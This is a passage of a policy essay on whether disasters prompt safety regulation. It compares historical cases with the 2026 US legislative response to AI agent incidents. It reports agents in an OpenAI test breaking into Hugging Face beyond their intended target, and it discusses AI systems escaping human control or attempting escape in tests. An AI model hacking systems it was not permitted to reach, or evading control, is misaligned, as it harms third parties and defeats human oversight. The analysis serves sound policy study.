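Both bills went to committee on the day their sponsors introduced them. By 17 September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee and none that had reached the House floor. That same week the House passed a bill on whether data centres should pay the full cost of the new power they need, an issue that affects voters' electricity bills.

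In September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress set up an agency to protect the public. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to break into secured systems without authorisation, which the agents at Hugging Face arguably had. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until safeguards were in place. Other members wanted to make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking.

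Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had just opened an investigation of OpenAI, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cited the incidents when they asked for a vote on a bill they had first proposed in 2025. The bill would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. The senators wrote that the swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

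According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), the House speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the November elections. He said that Congress should not smother American innovation. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

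Solender also reports that several new bipartisan efforts appeared in September, in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that AI could destroy humanity. The July bills followed the breach, but the September efforts followed both the breach and these warnings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### State laws, old and new

State governments began passing binding laws well before July. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and requires developers to report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 was also under consideration before the breach, so none of these laws can be a response to it.

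SB 53 might not have covered the July breach either. As signed, it makes loss of control of a model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition.

After July, California added two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. The incidents did not prompt either bill, since legislators had introduced both in February 2025, some seventeen months earlier. SB 813 began as a plan for independent bodies to certify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 as a plan for AI auditors to enrol with the state. The legislature's two-year session ended on 31 August 2026, so the bills had to pass by then or lapse.

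The calendar alone could therefore explain the timing. The incidents may still have won votes or discouraged a veto, since they made outside checks on AI companies easier to defend. Showing that would require evidence of amendments or changed votes after 21 July. At most, the incidents probably helped California finish something it had already started. The state had also passed SB 53 without such an incident prompting it.

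The European Union, by contrast, delayed some of its AI rules. Amendments to its AI Act came into force on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, and postponed the duties on "high-risk" uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, so the postponement was not a response to the breach. The postponed duties also deal mainly with uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which have little to do with agents that escape from tests. The amendments also banned, from December 2026, AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

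### The midterms and the position in early December

An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". In an exit poll at the midterm elections on 3 November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That question combined two subjects, and some of these voters were surely thinking about electricity prices or a building site near their homes rather than rogue agents. Crowell & Moring also count more than 40 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres.

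Democrats won both chambers in the elections, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A cross-party group of House members then launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. It plans to help write legislation and assess the causes of AI system malfunctions.

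The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the old Congress ended on 3 January. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. In early December, the Associated Press reported, in an article carried by WPXI, that there was no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

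A bipartisan push to limit chip exports was competing for Congress's attention. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding the limits to the year-end defence bill, which must pass every year. The AI safety proposals had no comparable bill to carry them with the leaders' backing.

### Was there a policy window?

Each of Kingdon's three conditions can be checked against the dates. The public knew about the problem from 21 July. Remedies already existed, since the proposals on monitoring, reporting and shutdown powers all came before that date.

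However, the remedies were less ready than their dates suggest. In December their advocates still disagreed over whether federal law should override state law, the same dispute that had held up oil-spill legislation until the Exxon Valdez disaster. Trahan's new version would let stricter state laws stand, but the July breach did too little harm to force her Republican partner to accept it.

The president and the speaker opposed new rules, and the House was about to leave for an election campaign. Politically, the case resembles the failed reform bill of 2010 more than the Oil Pollution Act. But the drilling and nuclear regulators could tighten most of their rules without Congress, whereas no federal agency has a general power to license AI models or set safety rules for them, so congressional politics mattered far more this time. The Commerce Department's export controls show that an agency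 can sometimes extend an existing power to cover AI, though this is a crude way to regulate testing inside an American company.

Disagreement about the cause probably also hurt the push for stricter regulation. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act believed the agents had gone rogue and the government needed the power to shut them down. Thierer described "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". If Thierer is right, the fault lay in how OpenAI ran a test, and the natural remedy is better containment, which the companies could promise to provide themselves. The accord largely adopts this remedy. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI had prompted the models to attack, but not to attack Hugging Face.

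The elections improved the chances of legislation but did not guarantee it. From January the Democrats will control which bills reach the floor, so a speaker's reluctance will no longer be enough to stop a vote. They will still need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. A few Republicans, including Hawley and Moran, have already backed bills, and Trump's own accord allows that some of its commitments might one day become law.

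## What the cases show about the need for a catastrophe

The lags below start at the Lion Air crash for the 737 MAX, the Washington Post's story for thalidomide, and China's first report of the outbreak for COVID-19.

| Case | Deaths | Earlier warning | Remedy ready? | Who tightened the rules | Lag to first binding step | Lag to main rule | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
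| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None directly | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Largely | NRC | Days (emergency instructions) | 19 months (emergency plans) | In force; NRC proposes loosening |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | 167 | Death on the platform, 1987 | Yes, onshore and in Norway | Ministers and HSE | About 14 months (safety representatives) | Almost 7½ years (safety case) | In force |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 | Transocean's North Sea close call, 2009 | Partly | Interior Department | 5 weeks (drilling halt) | Over 6 years (well control) | In force, partly weakened; agency reunited |
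| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 | The same aircraft's previous flight | Partly | FAA, then Congress | 9 days (directive to pilots) | 26 months (2020 Act) | In force, with one deadline lifted |
| Thalidomide in the US, 1962 | 17 affected births; many infant deaths abroad | Lenz's findings, 1961 | Yes | Congress, then FDA | Under 3 months | Under 3 months (new drugs) | In force, slightly looser |
| COVID-19 (US research rules) | About 15 million in 2020–21 | Laboratory mishaps, 2014 | Partly | White House | 3 years (funding ban in some countries) | 6½ years | In force for federally funded research only |
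| AI agent incidents, 2026 | None | Anthropic's breaches from April, then undisclosed | Partly | Nobody | None yet | None yet | Voluntary accord; bills pending |

Among the six older cases, COVID-19 was by far the deadliest and had one of the slowest responses. Three Mile Island killed nobody directly and thalidomide harmed few people in the United States, yet these two cases led to their main rules fastest. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and choosing the "main" rule involves some judgement. For example, the lag for Three Mile Island is nineteen months, but it would be about a decade if measured to the last rebuilt control room. Even so, the death tolls in these cases do not predict the lags.

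Agencies acted quickly when they already had the legal power to act, but their first steps were often crude. The NRC reversed its instruction about coolant pumps within four months, and a judge blocked the first drilling halt. Permanent rules took longer because officials had to draft them and companies needed time to comply, so a long lag is poor evidence of resistance. The safety case, for example, took the longest of the main rules in the table, although the offshore industry had asked for something like it.

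### Was a catastrophe necessary?

Governments often tighten safety rules without a catastrophe. American nuclear regulation was growing stricter before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and California passed SB 53, an AI safety law, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) gives the Acid Rain Program as another example. Congress created it in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants, and no single disaster had prompted it.

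Some remedies, however, had stalled until a disaster revived them. The nuclear industry had held off a requirement for better instruments since 1975, and the oil industry had resisted compulsory safety management systems for years. Ordinary politics can sometimes revive a stalled remedy too, as the acid rain case shows. Coal-state legislators blocked controls through most of the 1980s, until a new president and a new Senate majority leader supported the controls. Nobody can say how long it would have taken for a similar political change to bring in the offshore rules.

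A catastrophe in another country can also be enough to prompt stricter regulation. Thalidomide is the clearest example, but the gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people in December 1984, had a similar effect. A year later the House of Representatives voted 212 to 211 to make American companies report their emissions of highly toxic chemicals. Almost anything could have made the difference in a vote that close, but the leak had certainly drawn attention to the issue.

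Near misses changed little when only insiders knew of them, as with Davis-Besse, Transocean's close call in the North Sea and the Lion Air aircraft's flight before its crash. Near misses that the public saw, such as the door plug failure in 2024, drew strong responses. But the door plug failure followed two fatal crashes, and the photographs that moved Congress in 1962 showed children whom thalidomide had harmed. The laboratory mishaps of 2014 are better evidence that a near miss can prompt action without earlier deaths. They led the White House to pause some research funding within months, though only until 2017.

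Stricter rules therefore did not always require a catastrophe, but a visible event was close to necessary where an organised industry had already defeated the proposed remedy.

### Was it sufficient?

The first 737 MAX crash killed 189 people, and the FAA responded with instructions to pilots. Congress passed no offshore safety reform after Deepwater Horizon. COVID-19 killed millions before the United States banned federal funding for the research that some people blame for the pandemic. Balleisen and colleagues write that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have produced significant regulatory change either.

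An explosion at a coal mine in Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 miners in December 1907 and remains the worst mining disaster in American history. Congress set up a Bureau of Mines in 1910 but did not give federal inspectors the right to enter mines until 1941.

A catastrophe almost always produces some response, so the answer depends partly on how much change an analyst demands. The historian Edward Balleisen, who led the *Policy Shock* project on crises and regulation, separates "significant" from "cosmetic" change. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, his slides for a 2014 conference, he put a question mark beside Deepwater Horizon as a possible case of limited or cosmetic change. The well control rule came out eighteen months later. Balleisen also warns in the slides that the whole process often takes a decade or more, which is a good reason to distrust early verdicts,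 including those on the AI incidents of 2026.

### What predicts strong and lasting rules

According to Balleisen, significant change is more likely when, among other things, the government has already invested in reforms that stalled, the harm is severe, the victims and villains are recognisable, and there is a persuasive story about what happened. People must also feel that the crisis could affect "us", which can depend as much on whether they use similar technology as on how far away it happened. Repeated events help because they add political pressure and give specialists time to improve their proposals. The cases support most of these factors, but the support for severity is the weakest.

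Visibility gets a problem onto the agenda. A month after Three Mile Island, support for building more nuclear plants had fallen from 57 percent to 46 percent, and opposition had risen from 30 percent to 45 percent. Visibility depends partly on what people are used to. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, suggests that an accident may seem more scandalous in a safer society, which would help explain the reaction to airliner crashes. But few disasters have been as visible as the Macondo oil spill, which was shown on live television for weeks, and Congress still passed no safety law.

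Agreement on the cause seems to matter more. Lord Cullen's inquiry gave Britain one authoritative account of Piper Alpha, and ministers accepted every recommendation on the day the report came out. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, people could blame the airline. Americans still argue over where COVID-19 came from and whether OpenAI's agents went rogue or did roughly what the company told them to do.

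The best explanation for why some laws pass quickly after a disaster is that a proposal already exists and its supporters have settled their main disputes. Kefauver's drug bill had already been through committee when the thalidomide story broke, and only a few disagreements over oil-spill law remained in 1989. In 2010 and 2026 legislators also had proposals, but they had not agreed among themselves.

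The best predictor of binding action is whether an agency has legal authority over the industry. The NRC, the Interior Department and the FAA had that authority, but no agency had it over the testing of AI models. An agency with authority may still not use it, as when the FAA did not ground the MAX after the first crash, though it could have.

It is harder to predict how long a reform will last. Agency rules are easier to change than statutes because a later administration can rewrite them without Congress, as the Interior Department did repeatedly after Deepwater Horizon. Yet most of the NRC's requirements lasted more than forty years, while Congress changed its own cockpit-alerting requirement before the MAX 10 had to meet it. Industry support probably matters more than whether a reform is a statute or a rule. North Sea companies had spent over £2 billion on reforms by 1995, and repealing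 the safety case would not have returned the money. American offshore rules became a party issue, so they have changed with the president.

### Why the famous cases mislead

People remember Three Mile Island, Piper Alpha, Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX crashes partly because stricter rules followed. Studying only these cases means selecting them by their outcome, which statisticians call selection on the dependent variable.

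Suppose that a hundred serious accidents happen and ten lead to much stricter rules. A researcher who studies only those ten will find a disaster before every reform and may conclude that disasters usually bring reform, when nine out of ten did not. The researcher may also notice that a remedy was ready in all ten cases, but that doesn't explain why they led to reform if a remedy was also ready in the other ninety. The sample also leaves out every reform that happened without an accident.

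Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They picked cases in which some regulatory change typically followed, because they wanted to study how it happened, not whether it would. They quote earlier researchers who called the idea that crises spur regulation "virtually unexamined" by historical or statistical study. Adding a contrast case such as COVID-19 helps, but analysts choose contrast cases for their outcomes too. A better test starts with all events of a certain kind and checks what followed.

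### Natural hazards in 85 countries

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*. Using an international database of 10,976 disasters between 1970 and 2011, they measured how often disasters struck each of 85 countries in 2007–2011, along with deaths, people affected and economic losses. They divided each figure by the country's own long-term average, so a score above 1 meant a worse period than usual for that country.

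The researchers measured policy using government reports made under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a voluntary United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk. Governments rated their own progress on each of 22 activities on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers compared the average scores for 2007–2011 with those for 2011–2015.

Of the 85 countries, 63 reported progress, but countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters did not report more of it. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, and it changed little when the researchers used a different baseline period or controlled for income, type of hazard and starting score.

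Chile and Japan both had economic losses far above their 30-year averages, Japan's mainly from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Chile's policy score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase in the study, while Japan's did not change. Swaziland had the largest increase, 1.55, after a period in which disasters affected fewer people than usual.

These results are good evidence against the idea that more harm brings more reform. They are weaker evidence that disasters have no effect, because nearly every country has floods and storms, so the study compares worse years with ordinary ones, not countries that have disasters with countries that don't. Governments also scored themselves, although they had little reason to exaggerate because the agreement attached no rewards or punishments to the scores.

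The study's most serious limitation here is probably the short period it covers. A government had at most eight years, and often only four, to respond to a disaster and report the result. Britain's safety case would have been hard to detect in that time. The scores also do not always reflect changes in a particular industry. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 and imposed much stricter standards on existing reactors in 2013, yet its score did not change.

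### Votes in Congress after five disasters

The economist Matthew Kahn studied how members of the US House of Representatives voted after Three Mile Island, Bhopal, the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, the Exxon Valdez spill and the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn 2007) covers 380 votes between 1973 and 2002, and compares the 15 on bills tied to these events with the same members' votes on other environmental bills in the same year. On average, members were less likely to take the environmentalist side on the bills that followed disasters.

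Kahn's explanation is that when a disaster gives committed environmentalists the upper hand, they write bolder bills, which moderates then vote against. According to the university's announcement of the study, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), regulation did not shrink after these events, but members divided over how far to go.

His choice of votes probably exaggerates the division. He used votes that the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, had picked as important, and such groups tend to pick close contests. The House passed its oil-spill bill in November 1989 by 375 votes to 5, but the sample includes only four disputed amendments to it. The sample also omits the House's 350 to 10 vote, after Three Mile Island, for more money to train inspectors.

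An agency can tighten safety rules without Congress, as happened after one vote in the sample. In June 1979, less than three months after Three Mile Island, the House voted 235 to 147 against an amendment to stop the NRC from licensing plants in states without approved emergency plans. Fourteen months later the NRC adopted a similar condition by itself.

### Three coal-mine laws and the death rate

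Even when a disaster leads to a law, the law may not make anyone safer. American coal mines are a good test of this, because Congress passed several safety laws after explosions and the government counted deaths throughout. The 1941 law followed a series of explosions in 1940, including one at Bartley, West Virginia, that killed 91 miners. The 1952 law followed an explosion that killed 119 at West Frankfort, Illinois, and the 1969 law followed one that killed 78 at Farmington, West Virginia.

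In *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980) tested all three laws with an interrupted time series. They estimated the trend in the death rate before each law, then checked for a sudden drop or a change of slope once the law took effect. They found that the laws of 1941 and 1969 significantly reduced the death rate. They found no such effect for the 1952 law, although it followed the deadliest single explosion of the three.

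The content of the laws probably explains much of this. The 1952 law focused on preventing major disasters and exempted the smallest mines, but most deaths occurred one or two at a time in roof falls and haulage accidents. The 1969 law covered every coal mine, required frequent inspections and imposed fines. Coal-mining deaths fell from more than 300 in 1968 to about 140 in 1977, even though the number of miners rose. Lewis-Beck and Alford likewise link a law's success to its provisions, enforcement, target population and goals, and to its place in the sequence of laws.

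The study covers the law that failed as well as the ones that worked. However, researchers using an interrupted time series can still mistake the effect of another change for the effect of a law if both happened at about the same time. The result for 1969 is probably more reliable than the one for 1941, when American industry was changing fast as the country prepared for war.

Boden (1985), in *Government regulation of occupational safety*, analysed accidents at 535 underground coal mines between 1973 and 1975 and estimated that 25 percent more federal inspections would have reduced fatal accidents by 13 percent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources* that no reliable evidence shows that the 1977 mine safety law made mines safer. Both could be right, since the 1977 law may have added little to an earlier law that already worked.

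### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The severity of an accident can have little effect on the international rules that follow. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 and the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 both received the highest rating, 7, on the international scale of nuclear accidents. Chernobyl led to two binding treaties within five months, while governments responded to Fukushima with a non-binding plan.

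The Soviet government said nothing about Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion. One of the treaties of September 1986 deals with this failure by obliging countries to notify others quickly of an accident whose radiation might reach them. The other sets up arrangements for countries to help each other. The notification treaty came into force in October 1986, six months after the explosion, a shorter delay than for any main rule in the table except the American drug law.

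The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. It had the lawyers and engineers to turn them into treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Government experts drafted the texts in about four weeks that summer. The treaties were also easy to accept, because they required countries to share information and contained no rules on how to build or run a reactor.

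In September 2011 the IAEA's members endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety that encouraged countries to review their plants and invite foreign inspectors. Switzerland later proposed amending an existing treaty on reactor safety to require upgrades at older plants. Governments could not agree, and in 2015 they adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The duty to notify neighbours already existed, so the remaining weaknesses were in design and national regulation, where new obligations would have cost money and reduced governments' control. Much of Fukushima's radiation had also drifted over the Pacific, so fewer neighbours felt like victims.

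Two accidents are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Comparing treaties also understates the response to Fukushima, because Japan's new domestic standards changed reactors far more than either of the 1986 treaties did.

### What *Policy Shock* concludes

*Policy Shock*, which compares responses to crises in the United States, Europe and Japan, concludes that crises are neither necessary nor sufficient for regulatory change. Wiener, one of the editors, lists responses that include new personnel, better monitoring, stricter standards, higher penalties, reorganised agencies and research funding. Only some of these make regulation stricter. Which ones a government chooses depends on the institutions it had before the crisis, the type of crisis and the choices of policy entrepreneurs.

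*Policy Shock* (2017) argues that governments should prepare to learn from crises. Its publisher's description proposes standing expert agencies that would investigate causes and recommend policy. Balleisen's examples are the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, and the Dutch Safety Board. A standing body can check for years whether its advice has been followed, whereas temporary commissions like Kemeny's and the one on Deepwater Horizon disband soon after they report, often just as lobbying over their proposals begins.

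### Do hasty rules draw the wrong lessons?

Many critics of crisis legislation think that fear and anger produce bad rules. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes a popular theory that Congress regulates finance only when opportunistic activists push it during crises that neither they nor the legislators fully understand. Nohrstedt and colleagues also mention that pressure on politicians to "do something" can lead to hasty and disproportionate measures.

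After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security and moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into it. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the attacks did not justify this reorganization. Intelligence and immigration controls had failed, but the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had worked reasonably well. The federal government then concentrated on terrorism, tried to direct local emergency services, and paid less attention to limiting the damage from floods and storms. Congress returned some of FEMA's lost functions in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina.

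Birkland blames September 11 for only some of FEMA's problems. Before the attacks, the agency was already in decline and the Bush administration had cancelled its main programme for helping towns prepare for disasters. He also allows that Katrina might have overwhelmed even a stronger agency.

Defenders of crisis legislation can reply that a law passed quickly may follow years of preparation. The Oil Pollution Act, the ten-mile emergency zones and the British safety case all drew on older work. This is a good answer to the charge that legislators invent rules in a panic, but it does not show that they choose the right ones. Several months before September 11, for example, a government commission had recommended a homeland security agency built around FEMA, but that plan did not fit what went wrong in the attacks.

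Delay does not guarantee better rules either. The 2026 policy on dangerous biological research was late and still unclear.

Rules that politicians write in calm periods are biased too, because companies follow the details closely and most of the public does not. Kahn suggests that a shock may help scattered members of the public organise against a small group of polluters. Laws passed after disasters can also be too weak. Live Science's *Disaster Laws* reports that many proposals in Congress after Deepwater Horizon dated from the aftermath of the Exxon Valdez, when legislators had weakened them. The coal-mine results are evidence that a law passed after a disaster can save lives, but they do not show whether a calmer Congress would have saved as many at lower cost.

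Britain reduced the risk of hasty regulation after the Piper Alpha fire by separating urgent measures from permanent reform. Ministers ordered new shutdown valves in 1989 and left the design of the whole regulatory system to the Cullen inquiry. But this meant platforms operated without accepted safety cases for years.

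## If the first serious AI incident cannot be undone

Britain could take seven years to replace its offshore safety rules after Piper Alpha because the country was still able to act on what it had learned. Some people who work on AI doubt that this will be true after the first serious AI incident. They worry that an AI system could permanently escape human control, or that a pandemic engineered with an AI's help could kill much of humanity. Either would be an irreversible incident, after which society cannot recover or cannot regain the power to correct its mistake.

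No irreversible AI incident has happened, so nobody can measure how likely one is. The debate is mostly about whether governments could still rely on tightening safety rules after harm occurs, as they usually do.

### What learning from a disaster requires

A government can learn from a disaster only if society survives it. Enough people must also agree on the cause to choose a remedy, and the remedy must take effect before the next such disaster. The FAA's response to the Lion Air crash was too slow, because Boeing had not finished the permanent fix when a second 737 MAX crashed.

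People must also hear about an incident before they can learn from it, and AI incidents are easy to hide. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU's reporting duty has important limits. It cites two incidents that came to light only later, one involving RubyGems in May 2026 and the other an Australian government health portal in June.

Agreement on the cause depends on evidence that the developer usually holds. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked OpenAI to publish far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". METR published its own account a month later, which OpenAI chose to allow, whereas Lord Cullen had the authority of a public inquiry.

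In the older cases, though, lack of knowledge was seldom the main obstacle. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past accidents, concludes that people already knew the hazards well but did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. Davis-Besse fits that description. If this is generally true, a survivable disaster mainly creates pressure to act, and a society that does not expect a survivable disaster has to find that pressure elsewhere.

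### An illustration with invented numbers

In a simple model of how these conditions interact, serious AI incidents arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and a share q of them are irreversible. A share p of the rest lead to new rules, which take L years to come into force and then work perfectly. The values below are invented, and the results are not forecasts.

Survivable incidents that lead to nothing leave the odds where they were, so the outcome depends on which comes earlier, an irreversible incident or a survivable one that leads to rules. The chance that the irreversible one comes earlier is

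A = q / (q + (1 − q)p)

If the survivable one comes earlier, society still has to get through L years under the old rules. The chance of an irreversible incident during those years is 1 − e^(−qλL), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The total chance of an irreversible incident is therefore

A + (1 − A)(1 − e^(−qλL))

The table assumes one serious incident a year (λ = 1), of which one in ten is irreversible (q = 0.1).

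| Time until the rules bind (L) | Every survivable incident leads to rules (p = 1) | One in four does (p = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 7½ years | 57% | 67% |
| 2 years | 26% | 43% |
| 6 months | 14% | 34% |
| No delay | 10% | 31% |

The bottom row is the most important. Even a government that always responds instantly faces a 10 percent chance of disaster, because the first serious incident has a 10 percent chance of being irreversible. A faster response cannot lower the risk below this probability, q.

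Speed also matters less when governments usually ignore incidents. If only one survivable incident in four leads to rules, cutting the delay from two years to six months lowers the chance from 43 to 34 percent. Keeping the two-year delay but responding every time lowers it from 43 to 26 percent.

In the formula, the frequency of incidents is always multiplied by the delay. A two-year delay with one incident a year is as dangerous as a one-year delay with two, so a response is fast or slow only relative to the rate of incidents.

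The result is most sensitive to q, the chance that any given serious incident is irreversible. If one incident in four prompts regulation and the regulation takes two years to take effect, lowering q from 10 percent to 1 percent reduces the chance of an irreversible incident before then from 43 percent to about 6 percent. Much of the disagreement about warning shots is about the value of q. The historical cases can't be used to estimate it for AI, because q was close to zero in all of them.

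The model assumes that rules work perfectly, which is too optimistic, as the corroded North Sea platforms of 2007 show. It also assumes that rules never come without an incident, which is too pessimistic, since California passed SB 53 without an incident prompting it. Finally, it holds q constant, though q might rise as AI systems become more capable.

Past regulatory responses to disasters were slow compared with the recent pace of AI progress. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling roughly every four months. The ten-mile emergency zones took 19 months to become binding after Three Mile Island. At Anthropic's rate, task length would grow about 27-fold in that time, and about 90-fold in the 26 months between the Lion Air crash and the 2020 aviation law. Over the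 seven and a half years that the safety case took, it would grow more than a millionfold, which is a good reason to doubt that the trend can be extrapolated that far.

These figures measure capability, and a model that can handle a task twice as long is not twice as dangerous. Safeguards may improve too. But a rule that specifies equipment or procedures for the system that caused an incident could be out of date before it takes effect. Cullen criticized prescriptive rules for the same reason, in an industry that changed far more slowly.

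### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, the Duke University law professor who co-edited *Policy Shock*, has written about this problem since long before the current debate about AI. In a review of a book on catastrophes by the American judge Richard Posner, Wiener (2005) described a "tragedy of the uncommons". Some catastrophes arrive suddenly, perhaps only once, with no gradual decline to warn people, and leave "little or no chance to respond". He contrasted this with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people deplete a shared resource such as a fishery because each gains from taking more. Societies often avoid that tragedy because the stock falls gradually, prices rise and people have time to agree on limits.

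Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, gives three reasons why societies neglect such risks. First, people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an event that has never happened. Wiener calls this the unavailability heuristic. Second, very large numbers of deaths tend to numb people, so their concern does not grow in proportion to the harm. Third, penalties are a weak deterrent because an extreme event might destroy the institutions that would have to pay or punish.

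The public normally worries more than experts do about vivid dangers such as air crashes. He expects the reverse for these rare, extreme risks, with experts worrying more than the public.

Wiener concludes that the best argument for acting in advance is the inability to learn from experience. Uncertainty, which defenders of precaution usually appeal to, is on its own a weak reason to restrict something if people can try it, watch what happens and correct their mistakes. They lose that option if an incident is irreversible.

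People who want evidence of harm before they regulate are relying on being able to learn later. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that Governor Gavin Newsom and several members of Congress opposed a California AI bill because nobody had yet observed the risks it addressed. The paper argues that waiting for evidence before requiring transparency makes that evidence harder to collect. Newsom has since signed SB 53, which requires transparency.

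Wiener's account of neglect has some historical support. The warnings after Davis-Besse led to no action, and the public never heard of them. But governments have sometimes acted against a danger that had never caused any harm. NASA isolated the first astronauts back from the Moon for three weeks in case they carried lunar microbes. In 1994 fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left marks visible through telescopes on Earth. Four years later, at Congress's urging, NASA committed to finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre.

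Both measures were cheap, and no industry stood to lose from them, whereas AI companies have a great deal to lose from some of the proposed restrictions. The Moon quarantine also had an obvious flaw, because recovery crews opened the Apollo 11 capsule at sea, before the quarantine facility could contain anything. People also can't use experience to correct a precaution if the event it guards against never happens.

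AI fits only part of Wiener's description. It has already produced many small, visible incidents, and most Americans polled in September 2026 said the technology was moving too fast. The unavailability heuristic probably applies better to human extinction than to AI in general.

Wiener is also more cautious than some of the people who use his argument. The number of imaginable catastrophes grows as one considers lower probabilities, and if human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even the most far-fetched scenario justifies unlimited spending. Posner avoided this by valuing the loss at $600 trillion, or $50,000 for each of 12 billion present and future lives. At that value, removing a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction would be worth $600 million a year. Wiener thought the value per life much too low, since American regulators then used about $7 million, but a finite value at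 least makes it possible to compare dangers.

His second caution is that preventing one catastrophe may cause another. An attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. He calls these "catastrophe-catastrophe" trade-offs in a set of conference slides, *Risk and Regulatory Policy* (Wiener 2010). An obvious candidate in the AI debate is the argument in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that slowing American work on defensive uses of AI would be dangerous while adversaries speed up their offensive uses. That claim is disputable, but under Wiener's framework it has to be assessed before anyone imposes a halt.

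### Small disasters and the wrong lesson

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody should wait for a disaster, but for a different reason. They argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI capable of overpowering humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that gave people time to shut it down. They conclude that any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and that people will draw their conclusions about weaker systems.

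If a terrorist used an AI model to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say the real danger was bad people with AI, so they must hurry to build a better AI for defence. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies could say it was too stupid to notice the trick and the next one should be smarter. Both responses would speed up the development that Yudkowsky and Soares most fear.

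They also expect people to get used to warnings. An AI's attempt to escape in an artificial laboratory test is easy to dismiss, a slightly better attempt is no longer news, and by the time one succeeds, it is too late to respond. In their view, small signs do not add up to an alarm, because a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

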